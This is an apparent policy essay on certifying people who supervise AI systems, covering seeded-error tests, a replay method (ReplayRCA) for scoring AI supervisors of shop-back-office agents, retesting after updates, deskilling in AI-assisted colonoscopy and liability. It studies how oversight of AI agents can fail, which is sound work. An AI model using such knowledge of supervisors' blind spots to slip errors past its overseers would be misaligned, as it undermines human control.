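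The AI Act already contains one rule of this type. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person rejects 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair rejects 84%. The pair also rejects more true matches, almost 10% if each person wrongly rejects 5%.

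However, certifying an arrangement could easily become a matter of filling in forms. Htin recommends a framework of 36 questions for designing collaboration between people and AI. The questions may be useful, but a company could answer all of them without finding out how many errors get through. Certifying the arrangement could also miss a weak supervisor who works with a strong colleague.

A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring a test of the whole arrangement, with seeded errors and a record of each person's results. The certificate would state the test conditions, such as the highest workload and the display version, and would lapse if the company changed them.

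This is the best of the five standards for a legal requirement, because it makes the employer responsible for conditions that only the employer controls. It would still include requirements for individuals. Every supervisor should be able to show that they will stop the system when necessary, and anyone who may have to take over the work should have to hold a licence or pass a test of unaided skill.

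### An examination with replayed runs

Seeding errors in single answers is fairly simple. An agent's run is harder to use in a test, because an early mistake may not matter until much later, and the agent may correct it by itself. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a way to score supervisors on whole runs. The paper tested AI supervisors instead of people, but an examiner could adapt the method.

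The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The supervisor watched a recorded run and could intervene once, by replacing an irreversible action with another just before it happened. It was not told whether the run would fail. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

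When the supervisor intervened, the researchers restored the simulation to that exact moment, made the replacement and let the agent continue. They did this five times. They also let the agent continue five times from its original action, since it might have recovered anyway. The score, in percentage points, was:

success rate with the intervention − success rate without it − 5

If the agent succeeded in four of five attempts after the intervention and one of five without it, the supervisor scored 80 − 20 − 5 = 55. A harmless but unnecessary intervention scored −5, and approving everything scored 0.

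| AI supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Average gain in success on failing runs | Good runs interrupted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

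All five supervisors interrupted at least 95% of the failing runs, so a test that counted only interruptions would have given them almost equal scores. But the best supervisor prevented about 50% more failures than the worst. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early by making the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures afterwards. When it saw the complete runs and knew they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. An exam that asks candidates to find the mistake in a finished run could therefore overestimate how well they would prevent such mistakes.

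DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did almost as well as the top performer, although it had also been the agent in most of the failing runs. A fresh look before an irreversible action can evidently help even when the supervisor is no more capable than the agent.

For people, the examination might work like this:

1. The examiner collects runs by the version of the agent that the company uses. Some contain natural failures, some contain seeded errors, and most are correct.
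2. The candidate supervises them at normal speed, with the usual display and workload.
3. Before each irreversible action, the candidate can approve it, change it, stop the agent or ask a colleague.
4. The examiner replays each run several times with and without the candidate's intervention.
5. The candidate's score is the damage prevented minus the cost of the interruptions.

The examiner should measure damage in money, hours or injuries, because a run that deletes a customer database is much worse than one that gets a refund slightly wrong. Suppose an agent sends €5,000 to the wrong person in all five replays without an intervention, but in only one of five after the candidate intervenes. The average damage falls from €5,000 to €1,000. If the interruption costs €20, the candidate scores €3,980.

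The score must also reflect how often the agent fails at work. In the test by Canale and Soulis, 71% of the runs were failures. If only 2% failed, GPT-6 Luna would prevent about 7 failures in every 1,000 runs but interrupt more than 300 good ones. If each interruption loses 5 points, the interruptions would lose as many points as about 17 failures, so having no supervisor would be better. This estimate is rough because it depends on only eight false alarms.

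A person would also need far longer than an AI to take the test. The AI supervisors each made between 746 and 964 decisions, which would take a person 12 to 16 hours at a minute per decision. Spreading the test over several ordinary shifts would make it more bearable and show whether the candidate's attention fades.

Exact replay is possible only where the examiner can restore everything the agent has changed, as with code or a copy of a database. For a driverless car, a simulator would have to predict how other drivers would respond to the candidate's decision, and a poor prediction could make a good decision look bad.

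### When the system is updated

An update can make a supervisor's score worthless without any change in their skill. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. Fifteen are easy to spot, and the supervisor corrects 80% of them. The other five are hard, and the supervisor corrects 20%. An update removes 14 of the easy errors:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 20 | 6 |
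| Errors corrected | 13 | About 2 |
| Detection rate | 65% | 30% |
| Correct outputs spoiled (1%) | About 10 | About 10 |
| Errors after review | About 17 | About 14 |

The supervisor reduced errors with the old version but increases them with the new one, from 6 to about 14. The company might not notice, because the total after review is still lower than it was before the update.

Some systems change weekly, so employers can't retest every supervisor after every small update. They could test a sample of supervisors on new runs from the updated system, and retest the rest if the sample's scores fell. A major update or a new kind of task should suspend the certificate until this testing is done. During the suspension, supervisors could send outputs they dispute to a second person instead of changing them.

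Developers could help by stating in advance which updates would require a new test. Htin describes a similar arrangement for AI medical devices, in which the US Food and Drug Administration has manufacturers specify the changes they plan to make and how they will check them.

Better agents also produce fewer natural failures for examiners to use. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect new test items from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three consistent failures. None was usable, because the agent usually succeeded when they replayed the run. Examiners will therefore depend more on seeded errors as agents improve, although the remaining natural errors may be the ones supervisors most need to practise catching.

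### Does routine AI use erode skill?

A supervisor's skill may also change between tests. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures, which she called an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

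*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Like the English screening figures, these are not detection rates.

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, and more patients were sedated. The larger share of men probably doesn't explain the fall, since men were more likely to have an adenoma found. But Zhou notes that the patients may have differed in other ways, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

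The fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in either direction.

The Hospitalist reports that two of the researchers told a medical news outlet that the fall occurred among most of the doctors. But the doctors averaged only about 34 unaided examinations each after the AI arrived, which Zhou points out is too few to analyse each doctor individually.

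A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI:

| Examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
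| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a growth were 0.93 times as high after the AI period as before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high (0.53 to 0.89). These intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss.

Timing could also explain the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

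Neither study measured how well doctors notice the AI's errors. A doctor could become worse at finding growths without the AI and still be good at rejecting its false alerts. But noticing a growth that the AI missed requires finding it unaided, so losing that skill would also weaken supervision.

### Renewing the credential

The fall in Poland appeared within three months. If it was real, a serious loss of skill could go unnoticed under a licence that people renew every five or ten years. But the evidence is too weak to determine how often to test. An employer could start by testing unaided skill before introducing the AI, again after three months and then once a year, and adjust the schedule based on the results.

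Ordinary work records would not be enough. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor with 80% power, a hospital would need more than 800 unaided examinations before the change and as many after it. Testing the doctor on recorded cases with known answers would be faster, although test scores only weakly predict performance at work.

Sánchez proposes audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, but says researchers still need to check whether such audits are a good indicator of safety. The World Economic Forum article calls for regular practice without AI, just as pilots practice with the autopilot off. *Training future endoscopists* suggests setting clear benchmarks for newcomers to meet in finding growths unaided before they start to use AI. Otherwise, they might never develop this skill, which experienced doctors risk losing.

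Practising without the AI can harm patients if the AI improves their care. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A clinic that switched off the AI for 100 of every 1,000 patients would find adenomas in about eight fewer people.

Radiologists can practise more safely by recording their own opinion of a scan before seeing the AI's result. This keeps the skill in use, gives the patient two readings, and produces a continuous record of unaided performance. It takes more time than confirming the AI's answer, but a hospital could do it for a random tenth of cases. Similarly, a coding team could have developers write some changes themselves before seeing the agent's version.

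How much unaided skill to require at renewal depends on the job. A surgeon who may have to take over from a robot needs a great deal, while someone whose only task is to stop a machine when an alarm sounds needs less and should practise responding to alarms instead.

### Who takes the blame?

A competence requirement may be used to blame the supervisors who meet it. Htin describes supervisors as potential "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for a system they could not realistically control. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that regulators set people up to break the law when they require something people can't do reliably.

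Supervisors can also face blame whichever way they decide. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows wrong AI advice may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring it. The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A certificate could increase the doctor's legal risk, because a court might expect a certified supervisor to have caught the error.

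This is a strong objection to punishing people for missing errors, but a much weaker one to having a supervisor. Someone with the power to stop an agent is useful even if they never notice an error themselves. Suppose an agent starts sending 100 wrong refunds an hour, and a customer complains after one hour. A supervisor who stops it ten minutes later limits the total to about 117. If nobody has the authority to stop it until the next morning, 16 hours after it started, the total is 1,600.

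People harmed by a decision also need someone who can explain and reverse it. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, and regulators expect any human reviewer to have the authority and knowledge to change the outcome. A reviewer who catches few errors in advance may still correct many after people appeal, because appeals point to possible errors and often include new evidence.

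Accountability also gives companies a reason to improve oversight, provided it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. Htin starts from a US negligence formula, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a doctor can't see the pattern an AI has found, no reasonable effort would let them check it. But suppose the hospital could have bought a second check for $20 that removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 injury. The check would have prevented an expected $50 of harm, so the hospital was negligent to omit it, even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

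Htin would therefore give deployers a duty to make oversight workable and developers a duty to show that their systems are robust. Supervisors could remain responsible for what is within their power, such as answering an alarm, using the stop button and reporting that the workload is too high. Andrews notes that if the system causes harm, how closely they followed the developer's instructions may also matter.

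Examination results could protect supervisors from unfair blame. Suppose certified supervisors usually missed one type of error in the examination, as participants usually missed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. An employer could hardly call one of them careless for missing it at work. The same results would show that the employer had relied on a check that usually failed.
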